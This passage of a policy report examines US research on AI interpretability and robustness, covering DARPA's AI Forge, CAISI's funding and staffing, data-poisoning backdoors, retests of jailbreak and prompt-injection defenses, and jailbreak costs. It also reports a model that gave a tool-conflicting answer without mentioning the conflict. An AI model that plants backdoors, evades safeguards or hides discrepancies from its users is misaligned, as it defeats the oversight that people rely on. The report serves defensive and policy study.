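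The two sides differ less than this suggests. In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. That goal is ambitious, but it requires much less than understanding every mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 overview led by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, also has authors from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The real crux is whether a user needs to find a fault or to show that there isn't one. A partial tool can find faults. To see how far it can rule them out, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit finds such an objective 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

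(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%

An audit that found 99% of hidden objectives would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. The partial audit might be enough for a model that drafts memos, but 4% is still far too high for one that controls weapons, so the larger ambition has a practical purpose too.

So far, the evidence favors the practical side. Probes already work and take little compute, and in the language-switching case engineers found the faulty data without understanding the whole model. No one has come close to fully explaining a frontier model, and the work covered here does not show that this is possible.

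### How close is each challenge?

Researchers have a proof of concept for causal explanations that predict a model's behavior, but not a dependable method. In the Dallas example, they correctly predicted the effect of a change inside the model. DARPA wants operators to be able to make such predictions for a system under stress. Activation-reading tools have failed to improve predictions, which suggests that this goal is a long way off.

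Engineers who can't see inside a model need different methods to trace a long failure, so progress on activations contributes little. One approach applies the logic of patching to the record of an agent's actions. Suppose an agent that orders aircraft parts fails after 400 decisions. Engineers could restart it 20 times from its saved state after decision 200. If it fails in one of those runs, but in 16 of 20 runs restarted after decision 300, the trouble probably began between those two decisions. By halving the range each time, they could narrow 400 decisions down to one in about nine rounds, or 180 runs.

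This is feasible in a simulator, but in the field nobody can restore the warehouse to its state on Tuesday, and the supplier may have changed the model since then. The approach also works badly if the agent drifted gradually and no single decision caused the problem, which is one of the cases DARPA describes.

Automated explanation has advanced the most, because software can now describe activations in readable English. These descriptions can still be fluent but wrong, which is DARPA's main worry. Bazzani and Mossing improved accuracy by having another AI model reward true statements near the end of training, but the descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training. Running the autoencoder on every word of a long transcript also takes too much compute.

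Adapting a reader to a particular job carries a further danger. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) covers a related tool, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. Further training on the activations of a model with a secret word could leave the reader unable to detect the concept it was supposed to reveal. An auditor would then have no reason to doubt the clean result.

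Interpretability tools can already help explain individual actions by agents. In one of the Opus 4.6 cases, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations and an attribution graph both indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. But DARPA wants operators to follow goals, plans and memory through a whole task. If a method explained one decision in four and its successes were independent, it would explain every decision in a chain of three only 1.6% of the time.

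Interpretability has only a supporting role in evaluating AI-made science. In a case like the invented game results, a tool might warn a laboratory that an AI system represents its own data as made up, but it could not confirm that honestly collected data led to the right conclusion.

The work on test awareness is the most relevant to the armed forces, because the Pentagon relies on testing models before it uses them. Probes could also be useful soon as a first filter on live systems, if people are available to check the alarms. Suppose 100 of a million messages are attacks, and a probe catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 1,090 alarms, of which about 8% would be real. A staff could review that many in a day, but a crew with 90 seconds could not.

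None of these experiments used a military task or gave an explanation to someone who had to act on it under pressure. DARPA's earlier XAI program found that people can like explanations that don't improve their decisions, so researchers would have to test separately whether explanations lead to better decisions.

Access to weights and activations is the more immediate obstacle. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of software for making attribution graphs of models with published weights, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released natural language autoencoders for several of these models. University teams can therefore develop methods without a company's help. But to check the closed commercial models that the Pentagon uses, they would need the supplier to run the tools or give them access to the weights and activations.

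## What should robustness research deliver, and how close is it?

An enemy could try to mislead the intelligence unit's report-reading AI in several ways. It could publish doctored documents online and hope that they ended up in the model's training data. It could also send in false reports, watch how the unit reacted, and adjust them until the model ignored the reports the enemy wanted ignored. If several AI agents shared the work, the enemy could take over one and use it to deceive the rest. If the system kept learning from new reports, the enemy could gradually teach it something false.

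These attacks correspond to the first four robustness challenges in the June 2026 agenda for AI Forge. The fifth challenge is measurement. DARPA wants tests credible enough for certification officials to rely on when deciding whether the armed forces may use a system.

### Worst-case error

Tests of AI usually measure average-case error, the share of ordinary inputs that a system gets wrong. Worst-case error, the share it gets wrong when an attacker can alter each input, can be much higher. An ordinary image classifier may label 95% of photographs correctly, but almost none after an attacker has changed each one slightly.

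Worst-case error depends on what the attacker can do. No classifier can withstand someone who swaps the picture for a different one, so researchers first define a "threat model", which specifies the attacker's abilities. A common one for pictures allows the attacker to change each pixel value by at most *ε*. A defense that works under one threat model may be useless under another.

Adversarial training is the standard way to reduce worst-case error. Ordinary training adjusts a model's numbers, *θ*, to make its average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training minimizes the loss under the most damaging change the attacker could make:

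min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *δ* the attacker's change and *L* the loss. At each step of training, software searches for the allowed *δ* that raises the loss most for each picture, then adjusts the model to label the altered picture correctly.

Suppose two classifiers both put the label "tank" ahead of "truck" on a picture of a tank. Classifier A is ahead by 5 points, but it relies on thousands of tiny details, and changing every number in the picture by 1% can cost it 15 points. Classifier B is ahead by only 2 points, but the same attack costs it only 1. With the usual loss, ln(1 + e^−lead), the results are:

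| | Lead on the original | Loss | Lead under the worst change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 5 | 0.007 | −10 | 10.0 |
| Classifier B | 2 | 0.127 | 1 | 0.313 |

Adversarial training favors B over A, the reverse of ordinary training. But B is less confident on ordinary pictures, and adversarially trained models tend to make more mistakes on them. Adversarial training also takes longer, about eight times as long if each search for the worst change takes seven steps.

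The search might also miss the worst change, so adversarial training gives no proof that the model is safe, even within *ε*.

### A guarantee made from noise

Randomized smoothing does give a proof. The user makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every number in each copy, and has the classifier label them all. The most common label is the answer. If the classifier gives the top label with probability *p*A and the runner-up with probability *p*B, no change to the original picture smaller than *R* can alter the answer, where:

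*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, because 99% of the curve lies below that point. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01:

*R* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The proof works because an attacker's change only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change much. In this case, a change of size 0.58 would leave the top label with at least 88% of the vote. At 1.16 the guaranteed share drops to 50%, so the proof no longer guarantees that the top label wins.

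The user can only estimate *p*A from a sample. To certify one answer with 99.9% confidence that *p*A is at least 0.99, the user needs to run the model on about 690 noisy copies and get the same label every time.

The guarantee also covers only small changes. *R* measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers. In a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who spread a change of 1.16 evenly could alter each number by only 0.3% of the brightness range. The earlier example of a 1% attack has size 3.9, which is outside the guarantee. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each number there by half the range has size 43. More noise would increase *R* if the vote stayed the same, but the classifier would also make more mistakes, which would lower *p*A.

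Even this modest guarantee does not transfer to a chatbot, for the same reasons that earlier image defenses did not. A developer could delete or swap words at random instead of adding noise, then take a vote, but that protects only against an attacker who changes a few words, not one who writes the whole prompt. Voting also needs a short list of possible answers, because if 690 noisy copies of a question produce 690 different essays, there is no majority. The developer could have another model sort the essays into "harmful" and "harmless", but the attacker might fool that model too.

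### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to plant a backdoor. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more data and the attacker would need more documents. The largest model in a 2025 experiment trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length the experimenters used.

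In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, then measured how much less predictable the text became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on their scale meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 for models of every size.

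For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The number needed to poison a model probably doesn't grow with its size because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data.

The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues planted a more dangerous backdoor at this stage, which made a model comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

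The experiment does not show that anyone could do this to a commercial frontier model. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. A military backdoor would also have to do something subtler than produce gibberish, and that might take more documents.

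DARPA still took the result seriously. Its agenda mentions the danger from a "trivially small, constant number of manipulated files". DARPA considers guaranteeing clean data "likely intractable" for models trained on the internet, so it asks for models that stay safe when some of the data is bad.

One of its suggestions is to put a provable limit on how much any part of the data can influence the model. This can already be done for simple classifiers. Suppose a team divides its training data into 1,001 parts, trains a classifier on each part, and lets them vote. On one report, 700 vote "urgent" and 301 vote "routine". Each poisoned document is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. This means 199 poisoned documents could not reverse the result, but 250 might. The method is impractical for chatbots, because a chatbot trained on a thousandth of the data would perform badly.

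Filtering is less elegant but more practical. If a filter removed 99% of the poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 25,000 to get 250 through. The filter wouldn't need to catch every poisoned document, since 100 weren't enough for the attack to work in the experiment. But a clever attacker would write documents that the filter tends to miss, and would then need fewer than 25,000.

The remaining option is to look for the backdoor in the finished model. The detectors from IARPA's TrojAI program worked well on strong triggers but were much less reliable on weak ones. So researchers now have a good measurement of the attack, but no comparably strong evidence for any defense.

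### Twelve defenses, tested again

DARPA's second challenge is about attackers who learn from each attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere showed how much difference such attackers make by retesting twelve published defenses for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email.

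For most of the twelve defenses, developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But they had tested the defenses against fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack software given little computing time. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defense, gave it plenty of computing power, and checked the successes by hand.

| Type of defense | Number tested | Attack success when retested |
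|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that remind the model of its task | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% for one, 100% for the other two |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which type of defense is best. Results against a fixed list of attacks can also be misleading. One defense in the first row originally stopped 99% of the attacks in a standard collection, and one in the second row stopped 98%.

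The second row also shows why adversarial training has not worked as well for text as for pictures. Those three defenses were trained on attacks prepared in advance. Research on pictures had shown years earlier that this fails, and that the software has to search for new attacks throughout training. That search is quick for pictures, but for text it is slow and often misses attacks that a person would find. In one set of tests, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while people in a red-teaming contest with more than 500 entrants found a successful attack every time.

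Nasr and colleagues asked whether a determined attacker could get through, and deliberately did not limit the attacker's budget. They still think filters are worth using, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks. Their results don't show how much work an attack takes, and the answer to that question is more encouraging.

### The price of a jailbreak

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares how long the institute's experts took to break the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The experts looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological weapons and similar dangers. They found one for the first system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times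 as long, and required a new technique.

Both systems still failed, as has every system the institute has tested. Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, and jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, a UK AISI researcher said that jailbreaking the latest models took the team from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company.

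More capable models were not much better at resisting attacks. In one comparison by UK AISI, a model's score on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted them. The institute attributes the improvement in resistance to the effort companies put into their defenses. This suggests that funding more work on defenses can help, and that the problem won't go away just because models get smarter.

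Anthropic has published the most detail about the drawbacks of a strong defense. The first version of its defense used separate AI models, called classifiers, to screen prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this took 23.7% more computing and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a version that needs much less computing.

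The new system first runs a linear probe, which takes little compute, on the model's activations as the model generates its answer. The most suspicious 5.5% of traffic then goes to a separate classifier, which evaluates the prompt and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. This works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. It needed 3.5% as much computing as the older type of system. The older type, rebuilt for this comparison, flagged 0.073%, so the drop in refusals is smaller than the 2025 figure of 0.38% suggests.

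Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness, and no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The older system had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, or between three and four per 198,000. At that rate, chance alone would produce one or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time, so the new system is probably stronger, but this isn't established.

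Outside experts had also completely broken an intermediate version, although this took a lot of effort and automated tools. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

A successful attack may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two techniques that had got past the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the questions on a hard science test correctly, but only 32% under one technique and 49% under the other. The researchers warn that attackers could probably find techniques that degrade the model less.

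### Fifty-eight dollars or fourteen thousand

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of how much it costs to find universal jailbreaks for four frontier models. It broke known jailbreaks into parts, automatically recombined them into about 1,500 attacks, and ran these against the models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests on a subject. FAR.AI put the cost of finding one that worked for every subject at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost an attacker more than $14,000.

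FAR.AI concludes that weak security is a choice, because every weakness it found already has a known defense. This is consistent with the failure of all twelve defenses in 2025, because FAR.AI did not adapt its attacks when they failed. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, said it deliberately made the test easier than it could have been, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Known defenses can stop known attacks, a useful protection that two of the four companies lacked. The results don't show that known defenses can stop an attacker who adapts.

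### Is a higher price good enough?

The pessimistic view is that language-model defenses will keep failing. Twelve out of twelve defenses failed, and UK AISI's record is no better for defenders. Even Anthropic, which sells language models, writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

Most security has never been absolute. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they hold out against a skilled person with tools, and a bank buys one that will hold until the guards arrive. DARPA's second challenge similarly aims to raise the "computational and economic cost" for an attacker without making the system useless to its own users. UK AISI says even a temporary obstacle is useful, because it gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available.

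The comparison with safes is a good one, but it also implies that making a model harder to break is not enough if nobody notices the attempts. A company that runs its own model can see thousands of failed attempts from one account and close the account. But if an enemy captures a drone with the model on board, or if the armed forces use a model with published weights, the enemy can practice in private for as long as it likes. UK AISI found that safeguards are especially easy to strip from models with published weights, and that nobody can recall the copies to repair them.

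The attacker's budget also matters. Fourteen thousand dollars would discourage most lone criminals, but a foreign intelligence service could easily afford it. And while an attacker who opens one safe still has to open the next, a universal jailbreak works for everyone who obtains it until the company fixes the model.

Companies can fix a model quickly, but with drawbacks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It says the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards before the release. Within three days, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, which the safeguards were supposed to prevent. The government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it blocked everyone until July 1.

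By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. It also says weaker models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, a minor weakness kept a leading model out of use for more than two weeks. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the White House was by then speeding up work on a more systematic way to approve models.

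Raising the attacker's cost is a sensible goal for a service that its owner can monitor and repair, but a poor one on its own for a weapon that has to work while a wealthy enemy attacks it. DARPA seems to have moved beyond this goal alone. The newer agenda, on GovSignals' home page, also covers how to "restore secure operations after compromise or disruption", which assumes that some attacks will succeed.

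### Groups of agents

Security concerns are already slowing the government's use of AI agents. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* quotes CAISI's statement that such concerns in federal agencies "hinder adoption today". This evidence supports the Action Plan's argument better than the plan's own reasoning does.

For groups of agents, DARPA wants "provably secure" rules of cooperation that work even when some members are compromised. Computer scientists solved a version of this problem in the 1980s. In a group of at least 3*f* + 1 members, up to *f* can be compromised and the others can still reach agreement. A group of seven drones, for example, can tolerate two compromised members.

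But the theorem limits the number of traitors, and AI agents may be subverted together. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of subverting each of seven drones. If the chances are independent, the probability that it subverts three or more is only 2.6%. If all seven run the same model and the attack works on all of them or none, that probability rises to 10%. A fleet running different models would be safer in this respect, though harder to maintain.

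Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since seven loyal drones that receive the same false radar picture will agree on the wrong target. DARPA hopes for groups that an enemy is "architecturally incapable" of manipulating into catastrophe, and the mathematics of agreement is only a small part of what that would take.

### Systems that keep learning

DARPA says the military benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, but it doesn't give figures for either. Periodic retraining is slower, but it gives people a chance to catch bad data before the model learns from it.

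The hardest problem is telling an attack from a real change in the world. Suppose a unit gives its system the same 1,000 test reports every night and raises an alarm if more than 1% of the answers have changed since the night before. An enemy who changes 0.5% of the answers a night will never set off the alarm, and could change 30% of them in two months. Comparing each night's answers with those from the first day would reveal the change. But after two months of war, many of the first day's answers may be wrong, so the comparison would also pick up changes the system should have made.

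The poisoning experiment suggests that an attacker might need only 250 documents, or about four a day for two months. Souly and colleagues did not test a system that learns while in use, so the number needed to poison one could be quite different.

If a unit discovers bad data, it can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack, but it loses everything the model has learned since. DARPA therefore wants "online" unlearning, which would remove the effect of particular inputs without retraining the whole model. This would also require proof that no effect remained. The closest evidence in the poisoning experiment is that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, which is far short of removing it on demand.

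### What could a certification official rely on today?

An official who has to approve an image classifier could ask for a smoothing guarantee, which would prove that the classifier resists small changes to pixel values. The guarantee would not cover stickers, smoke or camouflage, so the official would still need field trials like those in DARPA's SABER program.

No such proof exists for a language model. The best evidence is a record of failed attacks that includes who attacked the system, how much they knew about its defenses, how long they tried and what they spent. For example, it is useful to know that independent experts who knew the design found nothing in 1,700 hours. A 99% block rate on a standard set of attacks is close to worthless as evidence, because two of the twelve defenses had nearly the same rate before they failed.

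A low price for breaking a model is more informative than a high one. If anyone can break a model for $58, the official can reject it without further study. FAR.AI suggests using its minimum standard this way in government procurement, and stresses that passing does not certify that a model is secure. The official would also have to check that the result was for the version under consideration, because both companies that did well in July have since released newer models.

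Most of this evidence also concerns an attack that is less relevant to the Pentagon. UK AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI mainly measured how hard it is for users to get dangerous help from a model. The Pentagon can trust its users more than most companies can, and has more reason to worry about enemies who plant instructions in the documents its agents read. The 2025 retests covered that kind of attack, and the defenses failed. Until better defenses exist, the official should assume that an enemy can take over any agent that reads outside material, and approve the agent only if it lacks the permissions to do serious harm.

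DARPA's fifth challenge should eventually make the official's job easier, but two of its requirements are hard to combine. The tests must be repeatable, so that officials can compare systems, and they must include attackers who adapt. Once a test is fixed, developers can prepare for it, and the test becomes another list of old attacks. A contest between skilled people avoids this problem but can't be repeated exactly. FAR.AI's compromise is to publish the general method, generate the attacks automatically and keep some of them secret.

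Officials also lack a scale for how bad a failure is, though software engineers have had one for ordinary vulnerabilities for years. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has published a version for criticism. It would rate how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The weakness Amazon found might have scored low on such a scale, and the government could have used that score to decide whether the weakness justified taking the model away from everyone.

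## Did money and staff follow?

The Action Plan provided no money, so its research program depended on the agencies' existing funds and whatever Congress added. By early December 2026, DARPA and NSF had told universities how much a single AI Forge project could cost, but they had not announced a total budget for the program or any awards. The administration has asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget, and Congress has not yet decided.

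The federal fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends. The plan came out near the end of fiscal 2025, DARPA announced AI Forge in fiscal 2026, and fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026.

### What AI Forge might cost

The natural place to look for AI Forge's budget is DARPA's budget justification book, which explains the agency's request to Congress. The fiscal 2027 book may not list the program separately, though this is unconfirmed. The Department of War drew up its request before DARPA announced AI Forge in June, and published its list of research budget lines, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), in April. DARPA also tends to give totals for groups of programs. Its 2019 exhibit, for example, did not show what XAI cost.

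A rough estimate of the yearly cost is $15 million, for ten projects at the first cycle's cap of $1.5 million each. DARPA expected "several" awards a year, so ten is a guess. At the prices in DARPA's June notice, the yearly cost would range from $3.75 million (five projects at $750,000) to $30 million (ten at $3 million).

These totals leave out computing and the cost of the nonprofit and the software company that handle administration. If those added 50%, the middle estimate would rise from $15 million to $22.5 million.

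Either amount is small for DARPA, whose recent budgets have been roughly $4 billion a year; $15 million is about 0.4% of that. The Institute for Progress (IFP) compares a budget of $84 million to "a medium-sized DARPA project". At $15 million a year, AI Forge would take more than five years to spend that much.

DARPA could therefore have started AI Forge without extra money from Congress, so the program's existence is not evidence of a larger budget. DARPA could also pay the first teams with money it already has, even if they start work in January 2027, because Congress normally gives the Pentagon two years to commit research funds.

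NSF and CAISI do not appear to have announced contributions of their own, so NSF could be paying for half the projects or contributing only advice.

### Four billion dollars for computers

According to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request includes $4.2 billion for Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, an AI computing program that received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026. That sum is 280 times the $15 million estimate for AI Forge.

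The Pentagon lists the $4.2 billion request under procurement, not research. The military could use some of the computers for interpretability experiments, but the figure doesn't measure military spending on such research.

The money also depends on a law that Congress may never pass. The administration requested all of it as "mandatory" funding, which would come through budget reconciliation rather than the annual appropriations bills. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the Pentagon's mandatory requests at $350 billion, out of a total request of $1.45 trillion.

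### NSF's budget

For fiscal 2026, the administration requested about $3.9 billion for NSF, and Congress appropriated $8.75 billion. For fiscal 2027, the administration again requested a low figure, $3.96 billion. The House bill would provide $7 billion, which COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) describes as a 20% cut. COSSA represents social scientists, and the administration wants to close NSF's social science directorate.

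None of these totals measures research on interpretability or robustness. A $15 million program would be less than 0.2% of NSF's current budget, so NSF could double or end its spending on such research whether its total budget rose or fell.

The totals do show the pressure on universities. NSF's main research account would fall from $7.18 billion to $6.44 billion under the House bill, according to a table in Harvard's *Congress extends government funding through December 11* (2026). The difference of about $736 million would pay for 490 AI Forge projects at the cap. The cut to research could be deeper, because the House bill has no separate account for education, and any education programs moved into the research account would take up part of the $6.44 billion.

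A computer scientist who loses an NSF grant might well apply to AI Forge instead. The government would then be paying the same person to work on a different problem, and the country would gain no research capacity.

### What has CAISI received?

In the statement accompanying its fiscal 2026 appropriation, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI (quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*). CAISI therefore had a maximum but no guaranteed minimum. Congress had set the same $10 million limit for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024, so the limit did not rise when the Action Plan gave the center more to do.

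CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026. Part of that came from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies update their technology. IFP notes that the loan predates the Action Plan. The rest of the $15 million is not clearly a response to the plan either.

In January 2026, Kratsios told a House subcommittee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). NIST requested an extra $16 million for CAISI in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, on top of an existing $11 million, and cited the Action Plan as the reason.

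That makes $27 million, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million. Both figures probably refer to the same request. NIST asked for $16.053 million in new AI money and allowed $0.947 million for inflation in its AI work, which add up to exactly the $17 million increase that Gates and Szakal list.

Most of the increase would pay for testing models. NIST planned to spend $11 million on rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and $5 million on research and published evaluations of frontier models. It expected to publish eight evaluation reports in fiscal 2027 with the increase and four without it.

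NIST's breakdown of the increase includes about $3 million for research contracts and $0.8 million for grants. Together, these could pay for two and a half AI Forge projects at the funding cap if NIST gave all the money to universities for interpretability research, which it has not proposed.

Congress had not provided the increase by early December. A stopgap law signed in early September keeps most federal programs at their fiscal 2026 levels until December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. CAISI may have begun fiscal 2027 with less money than the year before, because the loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. It would have lost about $5 million a year, a third of its resources, unless some of the loan was left over or NIST moved money from its other work. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can decide how to spend roughly 70% of the account that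 pays for its laboratories.

Some members of Congress have tried to get CAISI more money. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) asked appropriators to increase the fiscal 2026 amounts. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its supporters wanted more, but a House rule limits such bills to an amount set by the Appropriations Committee. Another draft would authorize $100 million, but CAISI could not spend any of it until Congress also passed an appropriation.

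IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to be fully equipped for everything the Action Plan asks of it. A limited version would need $26 million a year, but IFP thinks it could not collaborate with DARPA at all. IFP based these estimates partly on what organizations that evaluate AI said about their own staffing.

CAISI did collaborate with DARPA on AI Forge in fiscal 2026, with only about $15 million. CAISI's part in the program was probably small, since a few employees could comment on a list of research challenges, while supervising research at ten universities would be a much bigger job. It is also possible that IFP was too pessimistic, as it campaigns for a larger CAISI and so has an interest in a high estimate.

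### A small staff at DARPA

AI Forge needs few federal employees. Matthew Marge manages it from DARPA's IPTO, but Riverside Research and the Governing Council do most of the work of running the competition, according to GovSignals.

The limit of one abstract per university keeps the reading manageable. If all 129 institutions in the forum sent one, the reviewers would have about 645 pages to read, plus forms and CVs. Three reviewers who each spent half an hour on every abstract would need about 194 hours, or nearly five weeks of one person's working time. If each university could send ten, the reviewers would need almost a year of one person's time for every cycle.

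This arrangement has hidden costs. Riverside Research has to charge for its work, and the price doesn't appear to be public. The council's members are probably officials from the sponsoring agencies, which would pay their salaries, so that expense would not appear in AI Forge's budget. Technical supervision may be the hardest part to delegate, because someone has to notice by the third or fourth month if a twelve-month project is failing.

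### How many people work at CAISI?

CAISI does not seem to publish a headcount. The closest figures are in NIST's budget submission, but they cover everyone who works on AI at NIST, including people in its Information Technology Laboratory.

| NIST's AI work | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, planned | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time equivalents | 67 | 82 | 111 |
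| Appropriation or request | $51.0 million | $56.0 million | $73.0 million |
| Money committed | $38.2 million | $70.0 million | $73.0 million |

NIST asked for 34 new positions but expected only 25 full-time equivalents from them in the first year, because hiring takes time. A full-time equivalent is one person working for a whole year, so two people who each work for six months count as one.

The bottom row suggests that money was not CAISI's only problem. In fiscal 2025, NIST committed only three-quarters of its AI appropriation and carried the rest over, so it could plan to commit $70 million in fiscal 2026 after receiving $56 million. Most of the apparent rapid growth in fiscal 2026 was this unspent $14 million. The change of administration and a late budget may have delayed contracts, or NIST may have had too few people to spend the money well.

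Of the 34 new positions, 14 would be for AI research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists, and two for specialists in offensive hacking. NIST planned to pay most of the technical staff $143,913 or $169,279 a year. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 in its own estimate and thought senior researchers would need more. Frontier AI companies pay far more, so CAISI could struggle to fill the 34 positions even if it gets them.

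The center also uses people not on its payroll. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to help carry out the Action Plan as federal employees, guest researchers or in other ways. The budget's position counts would exclude many of the guest researchers.

CAISI is small, even counting its guests. Transformer reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than three times as many staff. Transformer also described CAISI's experts as among the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

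### Three leaders between April and July

CAISI has had more trouble keeping a director. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran it when it was the AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, a few months before Lutnick renamed it. In March 2026, its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced the center in a slide presentation by NIST (2026).

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its leader in April 2026, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

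NIST director Arvind Raman then became acting head of CAISI (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Commerce Department does not appear to have appointed a permanent successor by early December. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which has about 2,700 positions, so he can't give CAISI the attention a full-time director would.

Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research despite these changes. But a new director usually needs months to hire people and win the trust of other agencies, and neither Burns nor Fall had that long. A partner in AI Forge at DARPA or NSF would have dealt with three heads of CAISI in the four months around the program's launch.

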